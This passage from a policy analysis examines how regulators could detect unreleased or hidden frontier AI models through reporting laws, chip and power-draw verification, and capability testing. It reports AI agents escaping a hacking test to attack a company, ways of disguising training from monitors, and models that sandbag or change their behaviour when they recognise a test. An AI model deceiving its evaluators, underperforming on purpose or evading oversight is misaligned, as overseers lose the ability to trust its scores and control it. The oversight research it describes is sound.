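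OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report any of this. Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyse the question in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation. All three state laws define a "critical safety incident" by the same four categories, three of which require actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The breach didn't fit any of those three. The theft of an unreleased model's weights wouldn't either, if nobody had yet been hurt.

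The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. It has three contested conditions:

| Condition | For a duty to report | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer | The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers | They may simply have used every available means, and public reports didn't show whether they hid what they were doing |
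| This happened outside a test designed to elicit it | The test was meant to measure hacking in a closed environment, not provoke an attack on a real company | The whole incident began during a hacking test |
| The incident demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk" | The agents carried out a complex attack without human instructions | Nobody was hurt, financial damage was limited, and mass harm was still a remote prospect |

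Arnold and Llerena consider the second condition arguably met and the third the hardest to satisfy. They conclude that a duty to report was doubtful, but they don't rule one out. New York's law couldn't have applied in July because it had not yet taken effect. Any of the state laws would apply only if the models involved were above 10²⁶ FLOP.

A mandatory report might have added little to what OpenAI volunteered. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it was associated with internal use. OpenAI wouldn't have had to explain how the agents escaped, how long it took to notice, or whether it had seen similar behaviour before. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to investigate such questions and to refine the reporting rules as they learn more.

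They also criticize the law for requiring a report only after a developer has decided that an incident involved deception and raised catastrophic risk, since officials may need the report to find that out. They would base the duty to report on whether an event was unexpected, showed advanced abilities in a dangerous field or exposed a security failure. This would capture more useful cases, but companies would need clear guidance on what counts as "unexpected". Less urgent reports could wait for a regular filing, so that staff dealing with an incident weren't also writing a long account of it.

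Outsiders learned that OpenAI had a powerful unreleased model with considerable hacking ability because the model attacked another company and OpenAI then explained the breach. A similar model that stayed inside its test environment might have remained unknown.

### Two proposals for fuller reports

Two proposals from 2026 suggest what developers could put in reports on internal models. In one, Delaney and colleagues offer a common template for California, New York and the EU. They ask whether an AI system acting on its own, or an employee misusing it, has the means, motive and opportunity to cause serious harm.

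On means, the developer would report the model's scores on advanced tests, how many programming tasks it can do in the company's own code, and how much compute the company uses for experiments that AI designs. On motive, it would report how the model behaves in tests that appear unmonitored, and any misbehaviour in ordinary use. On opportunity, it would report what the model has permission to do and how well people monitor it. The developer would also report how many employees have access at each level and how it screens them.

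The template would cover any system that posed a higher risk than anything the developer had released, for example because it was more capable, had fewer safeguards, or was trained with a method that makes bad intentions harder to rule out. If such a system undermined the developer's previous argument that internal use was safe, the developer would have 14 days to report. The developer would report gradual changes quarterly. Under this schedule, a regulator would have heard about Mythos Preview by about 10 March 2026, four weeks before the public, provided Anthropic judged that the model had undermined its earlier argument.

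Charnock and colleagues propose disclosures on a model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Their list includes how an internal model relates to public ones, what share of the computing power for running models internally it takes, and how long it works without human direction. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. The paper gives priority to four items that it considers useful and relatively cheap to disclose:

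- the misbehaviour a developer watches for and how it plans to respond
- the main differences in ability between internal and public models
- the safeguards on internal models
- the share of changes to its training process that human experts review

Both proposals describe drawbacks to disclosure. According to Charnock and colleagues, figures on compute could reveal a company's research strategy or alert competitors to a new pretraining run long before release. If rivals saw a developer move a lot of compute into internal research, they might speed up too. Details of safeguards could help an attacker, and a company that must publish embarrassing findings may stop looking for them.

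Delaney and colleagues would put information about safeguards against malicious employees in a confidential annex. They also want companies to consider whether a misbehaving AI system could learn from a published report how to avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues suggest high-level public summaries, with sensitive details going only to regulators or trusted evaluators. These measures address concerns about competitors well, but, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, they don't reassure a developer whose main fear is the regulator.

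Charnock and colleagues also argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their reports leave a written record that could later be used against them. This seems too optimistic, because a record deters a dishonest company only if someone is likely to discover the truth, and Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders often can't verify what a developer reports about its internal models.

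Neither proposal would reliably give a regulator a full list of a developer's models. Delaney and colleagues would generally let a developer report on its most capable or riskiest internal model, with a note on why the argument also covers similar ones. Charnock and colleagues considered asking for the number of internal deployments but ranked it below information on what models do and how people monitor them. That ranking is sensible if the aim is to prevent accidents. But a regulator trying to explain a flat count also needs to know about models that were shelved because they disappointed, even though these may pose no unusual risk.

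Charnock and colleagues expect the main expense to come at the start, when a developer has to list its internal models. Sending the regulator the number of large models and their completion dates might then cost little extra, since it would take only a few lines.

### What companies disclose without a legal duty

Voluntary disclosure is uneven even for released models. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academic researchers, scored companies out of 100 on what they published about their flagship models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, but the researchers had added criteria and companies, so the fall doesn't prove that the same companies became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

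The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, also surveys them about their practices. Answering is voluntary, and some of the companies it graded in 2025 declined. A company might decline because of poor practices, legal caution or lack of interest, so declining is only weak evidence of any one of these.

Companies sometimes disclose useful facts about unreleased models. Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos Preview and described a 24-hour period of safety testing before the model's wide internal use. Charnock and colleagues take such examples as evidence that disclosure is feasible. The examples show that one company could disclose at a convenient time, but not that every company would report on a fixed date.

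### Which facts would separate the explanations

A regulator who could demand only a few facts should choose those that are likely to differ depending on which explanation is true. The following assessment assumes that the developer reports truthfully.

| Reportable item | Pairs of explanations it would help separate | Pairs it would leave together | Do current laws require it for unreleased models? |
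|---|---|---|---|
| Number of large models trained | Compute spent on other things and ordinary delay; compute spent on other things and disappointing results | Restraint in release and ordinary delay; restraint in release and disappointing results | Partly, through EU notification, if it applies |
| Compute by use | Compute spent on other things and disappointing results; compute spent on other things and restraint in release | Restraint in development and a commercial decision to use the chips elsewhere | No |
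| Date of first internal use | Ordinary delay and restraint in release, if the period is unusually long | Restraint in release and keeping a model as a private research tool | No |
| Internal test scores | Disappointing results and restraint in release; disappointing results and ordinary delay | Restraint in release and ordinary delay | No, although a risk summary may mention some |
| Reason for withholding | Restraint in release and ordinary delay; restraint in release and keeping a private research tool | None if the reason is true; possibly all of these if it isn't | No |

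The number of models is useful mainly for showing whether an unseen large model exists. Suppose a developer reports that it has one unreleased model larger than any the public knows about. The model could be waiting for a launch date, performing badly, or so capable that the developer is afraid to release it. The number is one in all three cases, so it can't show which is true.

The invented example from earlier shows how much the other items add. The first column of percentages gives the regulator's beliefs after the flat count. The developer then reports one unreleased large model. The regulator puts the probability of such a report at 0.5 under restraint, 0.2 under concealment, 0.8 under disappointing results, 0.1 if the compute went to other things, and 0.6 under delay or counting gaps. The figure for concealment is 0.2 rather than zero because a developer might report one model and hide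 another.

| Explanation | After the flat count | After the number of models | After test scores as well | After date of first use as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 20% | 25% | 36% | 53% |
| Concealment | 11% | 6% | 8% | 12% |
| Disappointing training results | 15% | 30% | 5% | 8% |
| Compute spent on other things | 34% | 9% | 8% | 11% |
| Delay or counting gaps | 20% | 30% | 43% | 16% |

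The number of models makes it much less likely that the compute went to other things, but leaves restraint, disappointing results and delay with similar probabilities. Next, the developer reports that the model scores far above its released ones. The regulator gives this report a probability of 0.8 under each of restraint, concealment and delay, 0.5 if the compute went to other things, and 0.1 under disappointing results, so disappointing results are now unlikely.

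Finally, the regulator learns that staff have been using the model for a year. It judges that such a long period is four times as likely under each of the other explanations as under delay, which makes restraint the leading explanation at 53 percent. The ratio isn't higher because the delay row includes developers that keep a model as a private research tool. To tell these developers from cautious ones, the regulator would need to know the true reason for withholding the model, which is the easiest item to misstate.

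The estimated probability of concealment ends at 12 percent, about where it started. The developer supplied all the facts, and they could all be true of the model it reported even if it was concealing another.

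## Checks that do not depend on the developer's word

A developer that reports truthfully on one unreleased model may be hiding another. To find out, the regulator needs verification, meaning checks that don't rely on the developer's word. A hidden model could come from declared chips whose owner misreports their use, or from undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems. A regulator has to solve both, because it could check every declared chip and still miss an undeclared data centre, or have a complete list of chips without knowing what they computed.

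### Matching chips to training runs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check known chips. Governments would first compile a directory of who owns each AI chip, starting at the few factories that make them. Firmware, the software built into each chip, would interrupt the chip at random moments and save whatever part of a model is in its memory. Developers spread a large model over many chips, so each snapshot would hold only a piece of it. The firmware would also compute a hash of that piece, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the piece but wouldn't reveal its contents.

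The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data in order, the settings, and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors pick chips at random from the directory, check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering, and read the hashes. For every hash, the developer must produce a training transcript that leads to the hashed piece of a model.

Repeating a whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the inspectors repeat only a few stretches. They start from one saved copy, train it on the next batches of data, and check whether the result is close to the next saved copy. The two won't match exactly, because small hardware-level differences add up. The inspectors do this on an isolated computer that both sides trust, so they never see the data or the model. Once they accept a transcript of a run, they can work out how much compute it used and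 whether it broke a rule.

This would give the regulator a checked list of the large models that a developer trained on known chips, which is nearly what the reporting laws leave out. The list would show whether an unreported model existed, but not why the developer was holding it back.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a share p of a developer's chips carry evidence of a forbidden run. An inspector who picks one chip at random misses the evidence with probability 1 − p. If the picks are independent, n of them all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

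chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of chips carry evidence of a forbidden run, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95 percent chance of finding it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A clean result therefore cuts the odds of such a run about twentyfold. This holds whether the developer owns 30,000 chips or 3 million. If only 0.1 percent carry evidence, inspectors need to check about 3,000 chips for the same chance of detection.

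Shavit calculates p from the size of the run:

p = (chips used in the run ÷ chips owned) × chance that a chip in the run saved a snapshot

A chip that takes a snapshot every ten days on average has a 95 percent chance of saving at least one in 30 days. Only snapshots taken after the run passed the legal limit are evidence, so Shavit's guarantee covers runs of at least twice the limit. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the second 10²⁶ would take about 3,200 H100s running at full speed for a year. If the developer has 200,000 H100s, inspecting one at random would have about a 1.5 percent chance of finding evidence, and roughly 150 inspections over the year would give a 90 percent chance of detection. Real runs are easier to catch because they fall short of full speed and so need more chips.

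Small runs are much harder to catch. Shavit calculates that if an owner has 100,000 chips, catching a run of 1.3×10²⁶ FLOP would take about 60 inspections a year, but catching one the size of GPT-3 (3×10²³ FLOP) would take about 24,000. He estimates that 232 inspectors would be enough to catch runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. That estimate assumes a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The number of inspections would double if the stock's total computing power doubled.

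The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise the evidence when they find it. If each incriminating chip had an independent 50 percent chance of exposing the run, 300 picks would give a 78 percent chance of catching it, and more picks could raise that to the chance the formula gives. But if a false transcript has a 50 percent chance of passing the check, and a transcript that passes for one chip passes for all of them, no number of picks can raise the chance of detection above 50 percent.

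Shavit's design does not solve the problem of proving that a transcript is genuine. The methods available at the time relied on rules of thumb, and researchers had already fooled the original one. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed tests for faked code and data among the open problems. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call a computer that both sides trust "a tall order". Many chips already in use may also lack the necessary security features.

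### Telling training from serving

A simpler check is to find out whether a chip is training a model or answering users' questions. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip and built a classifier that distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. Over five rounds, they devised ways to disguise training and then improved the classifier. It caught an average of 92 percent of training under types of disguise it hadn't seen before, but only 43 percent under the hardest type.

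Even with 98 percent accuracy, the classifier would raise many false alarms in a large data centre. It wrongly flagged about 3 percent of non-training work as training. If a developer secretly used 1 percent of its 200,000 chips for training, one round of readings would flag about 2,000 chips that were training and 6,000 that were not. More readings would help only if the errors were random, rather than caused by particular kinds of non-training work.

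The readings also pass through software that the chips' owner controls, so inspectors can rely on them only if the chips are strongly protected against tampering. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) looked for signals that would be useful even if inspectors trusted neither the chip nor its host computer. Delays in timing and memory access revealed something about how busy a chip is, but inspectors want to know more than that.

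In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided the owner's software by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even on models it hadn't seen. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. When the classifier learned from three disguises and was tested on the fourth, it detected training at least 99 percent of the time for three of the four, but only 48 to 88 percent of the time for the hardest. Adding a rule aimed at the hardest disguise raised detection to at least 98 percent.

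Both of these classifiers learned from examples of training, so training disguised in a new way might get past them. The monitor in Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, learns only what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. On one H200 running a small model, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, monitoring 200,000 chips would produce over half a million false alarms a day. Inspectors would probably have to ignore single alarms and look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run would cause.

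The monitor also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. If inspectors leave out one kind of declared work by mistake, they notice because the monitor raises alarms almost constantly whenever that work runs. But if the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a problem.

A single meter for the whole building would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. It caught at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Over a day of observation, runs using the best of eight disguises escaped detection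 13 percent of the time. In small-scale training, that disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result, so a developer using it would need more chips and would be easier to catch by sampling. But the power data were simulated, and other work with a similar rhythm can set off the detector.

### How much could still be hidden?

A regulator with a compute threshold also needs to know how much hidden work might have taken place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much a perfect power meter could rule out. Every operation takes energy, but how much depends on details that the inspector can't see. This leaves room for hidden work:

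most hidden work = uncertainty about the energy that honest work would use ÷ least energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips showed that, in the worst case, a meter alone can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chips' declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. If inspectors can also repeat the declared work under observed conditions, and other restrictions apply, the limit falls to 5.9 percent. If that limit also applied to 200,000 H100s, a developer could still hide about 9×10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, just under the 10²⁶ threshold. On these numbers, a meter is more useful alongside other checks than in place of them.

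Scher and Thiergart describe another approach called compute accounting. Inspectors add up the computation the chips could have done, subtract the work they have confirmed, and check whether enough remains for a forbidden run. The developer with 200,000 H100s could complete about six runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so inspectors would have to account for about 84 percent of the total to rule out one such run. For a site with the power of 1.5 million H100s, the share would be 98 percent.

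Scher and Thiergart point out that access can often substitute for unfinished technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. They could also limit how much data passes between groups of chips, so that each group can still answer users' questions but the groups can't efficiently train a large model together. This wouldn't require access to the developer's code.

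### Finding undeclared chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, which makes any single site less important, and the chip supply chain is narrow. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, also considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold. Smuggled chips are a particular problem because they may not appear in formal records.

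Whether chips already in use can be detected depends mostly on the size of the site. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellites can reliably detect a site with about 10,000 H100s, which uses around 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can look like an ordinary commercial building. A classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. Electricity records can narrow the search, but they don't show which sites are used for AI, because between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, and so do many factories and cryptocurrency mines.

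These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. According to the paper, sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might stay hidden if someone actively concealed them, although the largest would be difficult to hide. At 40 percent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five months.

To use Bayes' rule, the regulator needs the probability that a search would find a covert project if one existed. *How to Catch a GPU* gives size limits instead, and says it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies could find by combining every method. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers are. The regulator should therefore work with a wide range of detection rates, perhaps 30 to 90 percent, and two honest analysts could easily disagree about how strongly a fruitless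 search counts against a covert project.

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI because dangerous models will need less and less hardware. By the paper's estimates, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls between threefold and sixtyfold each year. Even at the threefold rate, a model that now takes 10,000 H100s would need about 1,100 in two years, far too few for satellites to detect reliably. Governments could also lose this ability if chips spread to uncooperative states, if states refuse inspections, or if someone releases a dangerous model. Barnett wants governments to act early because they may not recognise the point of no return.

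This argument is strongest for a government that wants near certainty that nobody is training a dangerous model. Barnett accepts that some of the monitoring matters less to governments that would settle for lower assurance. Shavit also expects the most concerning training runs to be near the frontier, where they should remain detectable with few inspections. A regulator trying to explain a flat count of the largest models therefore has an easier task than one trying to stop every dangerous model.

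### Insiders, interviews and intelligence

Baker and colleagues, drawing on 18 expert interviews, describe six layers of verification. Three of them rely on people.

| Layer | What it would provide | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs of what each chip did | Unsolved security problems; old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
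| Outside sensors | Power and similar readings, to compare with declared work | Unsolved technical problems; need for trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Hard for other countries to check |

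If each of the six layers independently caught a violation half the time, all six together would miss it 1.6 percent of the time. Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent, but some could fail together. For example, an incomplete list of chips could weaken all three technical layers. The technical layers also need substantial research before governments can rely on them, while the layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation.

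*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers the harder task of verifying a ban on certain kinds of AI research. About half of the innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that needed fewer than eight H100s, so counting chips wouldn't be enough. Scher lists 28 mechanisms. Eight target covert projects, 12 monitor declared organisations, five check how declared chips are used, and three limit the spread of dangerous AI and the methods behind it. Five of the 28, such as educating researchers, aren't verification in the usual sense.

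Scher suggests placing permanent auditors in declared organisations, citing the inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspectors could also test AI models for improvements that the declared research doesn't explain. This could help detect held-back models, because a small model that does unexpectedly well may have learned from a larger one that its developer never declared. The improvement may also come from a better method, so it would justify questions rather than penalties.

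Scher's first choice against covert projects is whistleblowers. A programme could copy the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Other options include interviews, sting operations and international search warrants. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets states demand a short-notice inspection of any site in a member country, which that country cannot refuse, but no state has used this power.

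The sampling formula also gives a rough estimate of how much whistleblowers might add. If 1,000 people know about a hidden model and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. With 100 people, it is below 10 percent. Staff at American AI companies do sometimes talk, as two dozen did to Axios in November. But the independence assumption is doubtful, because fear and careful recruitment can keep everyone on a project quiet.

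### Three weapons programmes

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how badly the independence assumption can fail. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans such weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and then expanded its own programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian pharmaceutical work. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. If 30,000 people each had an independent 0.01 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would have been 95 percent. But the first senior Biopreparat scientist to defect, Vladimir Pasechnik, did not reach the West until 1989.

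In 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but some Western scientists found the official explanation plausible. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. The innocent explanation had lasted 13 years because outsiders had no right to inspect the laboratory.

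In Iraq, outsiders made the opposite mistake. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles and to let inspectors supervise their destruction. Iraq declared some, then secretly destroyed many others that summer without keeping adequate records. When it later said the weapons were gone, inspectors couldn't reconcile this with what Iraq had made and imported. Iraq had also denied until 1995 ever having an offensive biological weapons programme, which made its other denials hard to believe.

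Inspectors returned in late 2002 and found no stockpiles. The American and British governments gave this little weight and invaded in March 2003. The US-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Saddam Hussein's wish to keep his enemies guessing explains part of the confusion, but the missing records would have made it hard for even an honest government to prove it had disarmed.

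An AI developer that shelved a large model and deleted the training records would have the same problem. Shavit suggests that companies could take an easy precaution now by publishing hashes of their training transcripts. A hash would reveal nothing about the model, but it would later show that the developer hadn't rewritten the transcript. It wouldn't rule out that the developer had trained other models.

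South Africa secretly took apart its six nuclear bombs before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and did not reveal them until 1993, after destroying the designs. But it had kept operating records from its uranium enrichment plant, and it gave IAEA inspectors broad access to sites and former staff. The inspectors compared the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced with the amount South Africa declared. They investigated an apparent discrepancy, concluded that the accounts were consistent, and found no sign of a remaining weapon. This worked both because the records were good and because South Africa's government wanted the inspectors to succeed.

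### Where the comparison with AI fails

Compute accounting resembles the uranium accounting in South Africa, but it works only for training. A nuclear bomb needs a certain amount of uranium, which can't be in two places at once, whereas a model is a file that people can copy. Barnett says the best openly available models take up about one terabyte, which would fit on a portable drive. A model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. Barnett concludes that it may be impossible to prove to other states that a developer has deleted every copy. Inspectors might therefore be able to confirm restraint in development, but they could hardly confirm that a held-back model no longer exists.

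Unlike an anthrax bomb, a stock of 100,000 AI chips doesn't show an inspector that something is wrong, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. AI research may also be harder to detect than past weapons programmes. Scher notes that chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and that the research needs relatively few chips.

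Iraq, the Soviet Union and South Africa all had international obligations against which others could judge their conduct. But no current American law requires an AI developer to list all its large models, so inspectors would often have no declaration to check. Developers do have one advantage over South Africa, because their computers can record training automatically, in far more detail than a factory's old paperwork.

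AI inspections would also have to be much faster than nuclear ones. The IAEA spent about two years examining South Africa's nuclear programme, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. A developer would probably replace a held-back model several times before a two-year inspection ended.

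## Decisions made on unclear test results

Once a regulator knows that a held-back model exists, someone still has to work out how dangerous it is. Developers and evaluators usually test the model and compare its scores with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. A high score is fairly good evidence of ability if the model didn't cheat, but a low score is harder to interpret.

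### Why a low score is ambiguous

A model may score low because it lacks the ability or because the test is at fault. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated network designed to test attacks on industrial control systems. The model failed, but AISI points out that it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the failure doesn't necessarily mean it is bad at attacking industrial equipment. AISI also expects scores on its tests to keep rising if models get more computing power while they work.

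The model may also be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that this is hard to detect because testers have to compare the score with the model's real ability, which they may not know. Finally, the model may recognise that it is in a test and change its behaviour, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Sandbagging and evaluation awareness can occur separately. A developer can train a model to fail certain tests without the model recognising that it is being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual instead of underperforming.

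This makes internal test scores, one of the more useful items in a developer's report, less informative for the regulator. In the invented example, a high score almost ruled out disappointing results as an explanation for the flat count. A low score would have supported that explanation, but only if the regulator could trust it.

### AISI's auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether evaluators can catch a sandbagging model. A "red team" prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform unless the input contained a secret password. Supplying the password let the researchers prove that these two models still had the missing ability. A "blue team" of three or four people then had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had made any of the models.

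One sandbagger, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model across many subjects. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones, it correctly answered 11 with the password. Without the password, it counted the trombones as one and answered 8, which looks like a natural mistake for a weak model. The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on hacking tasks. Its trigger was the number of spaces used to indent its tool descriptions.

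The red team gave two of the three harmless models odd habits to make them look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a small model that the red team had padded to look larger, so its scores seemed too low for its size.

The blue team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and using probes to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models on a few correct answers.

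| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly before training and two after it. Tossing a coin for each model would have got two or three right on average. Before training, the team flagged one of the two sandbaggers and all three harmless models. If a regulator took these numbers literally despite the tiny sample, a flag would count as evidence that a model was harmless. Cedar was the only model the team was confident about deploying.

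The most useful result was that training on a single correct answer to a question from the same test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks, and the researchers found only later that it worked there too. But the same training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less to someone choosing safeguards, who mainly needs to know what the model can do, than to a regulator investigating concealment, who also needs to know whether somebody hid it.

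Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models in this way to remove any sandbagging, but they warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms for reasons of its own. A model that reasons about its strategy in writing, however, might be easier to catch than these models, which the red team trained directly to underperform. The researchers had only one blue team and ten models, including those from a trial game, so they couldn't estimate a detection rate for the regulator to use in Bayes' rule.

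Later work has tried a test from neuropsychology. People who score far below chance on multiple-choice questions must know the answers and be avoiding them, because people who don't know the answers should score about as well as chance. With 100 questions and four choices each, guessing gives 25 correct answers on average, and 15 or fewer only about 1 percent of the time. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this test to small language models that had instructions to underperform. The models favoured certain positions in the list of choices instead of avoiding the right answers. If the right answers are spread evenly over the positions, this produces a score close to chance, which looks like ignorance. Cedar would also pass this test, because it copied the mistakes of a model that really was weak.

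Probes have limits too. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that their performance varies from model to model and that they have difficulty detecting unfamiliar kinds of deception.

### Models that recognise a test

Evidence of evaluation awareness has grown quickly, but most of it concerns how models behave rather than what they can do. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post published by OpenAI and written jointly with Apollo Research, examined part of the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's o3 model. This stage aimed to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. During it, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. (Alignment tests check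 whether a model behaves as its developer intends.)

The rate at which the model spotted tests stayed at zero on tests of ability, such as hacking skill, so the 20.6 percent figure doesn't apply to them. But broader reasoning about who might be grading or watching the model became more common on both types of test.

In one test of sandbagging, researchers told the model that scoring above a certain level would stop its deployment. During one stage of training, the model reasoned more and more about being tested, but not in a version where scoring below that level would stop deployment. Between the end of that stage and the finished o3, the share of samples with deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. Real tests rarely announce such consequences, so the rate elsewhere could be much lower. The result still shows that a model can deliberately underperform on an ability test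 without anyone training it specifically to do so.

In another test, which tempted the model to falsify records, the rate of bad behaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent over the same interval. The model's written reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. The model might have learned to behave well for the right reasons or to stop writing such thoughts down. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell which had happened.

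Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, raises the same doubt in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. If a model mentions the test in 20 percent of cases, he asks, how far can anyone trust the other 80 percent? He describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's reasoning. Covert misbehaviour became more common when they removed remarks about being in a test, and less common when they added such remarks.

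Other studies disagree about how much these remarks matter. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that the remarks had little effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved, and Aranguri and Bloom, who found that they made Kimi K2.5 refuse more harmful requests. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognising a test, writing that it has done so, and acting on it. Part of the difficulty is that researchers can easily count only the written remarks.

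The remarks may become more frequent simply because developers train for longer. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compares two versions of an open model that differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. The remarks were roughly twice as frequent in the version trained for longer.

For now, evaluation awareness seems a stronger reason to doubt a model's good behaviour in tests than to doubt a low score on an ability test, which is more likely to come from a badly designed test. But safety arguments often depend on both kinds of test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also lists as limitations that hidden capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than Anthropic believes.

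### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

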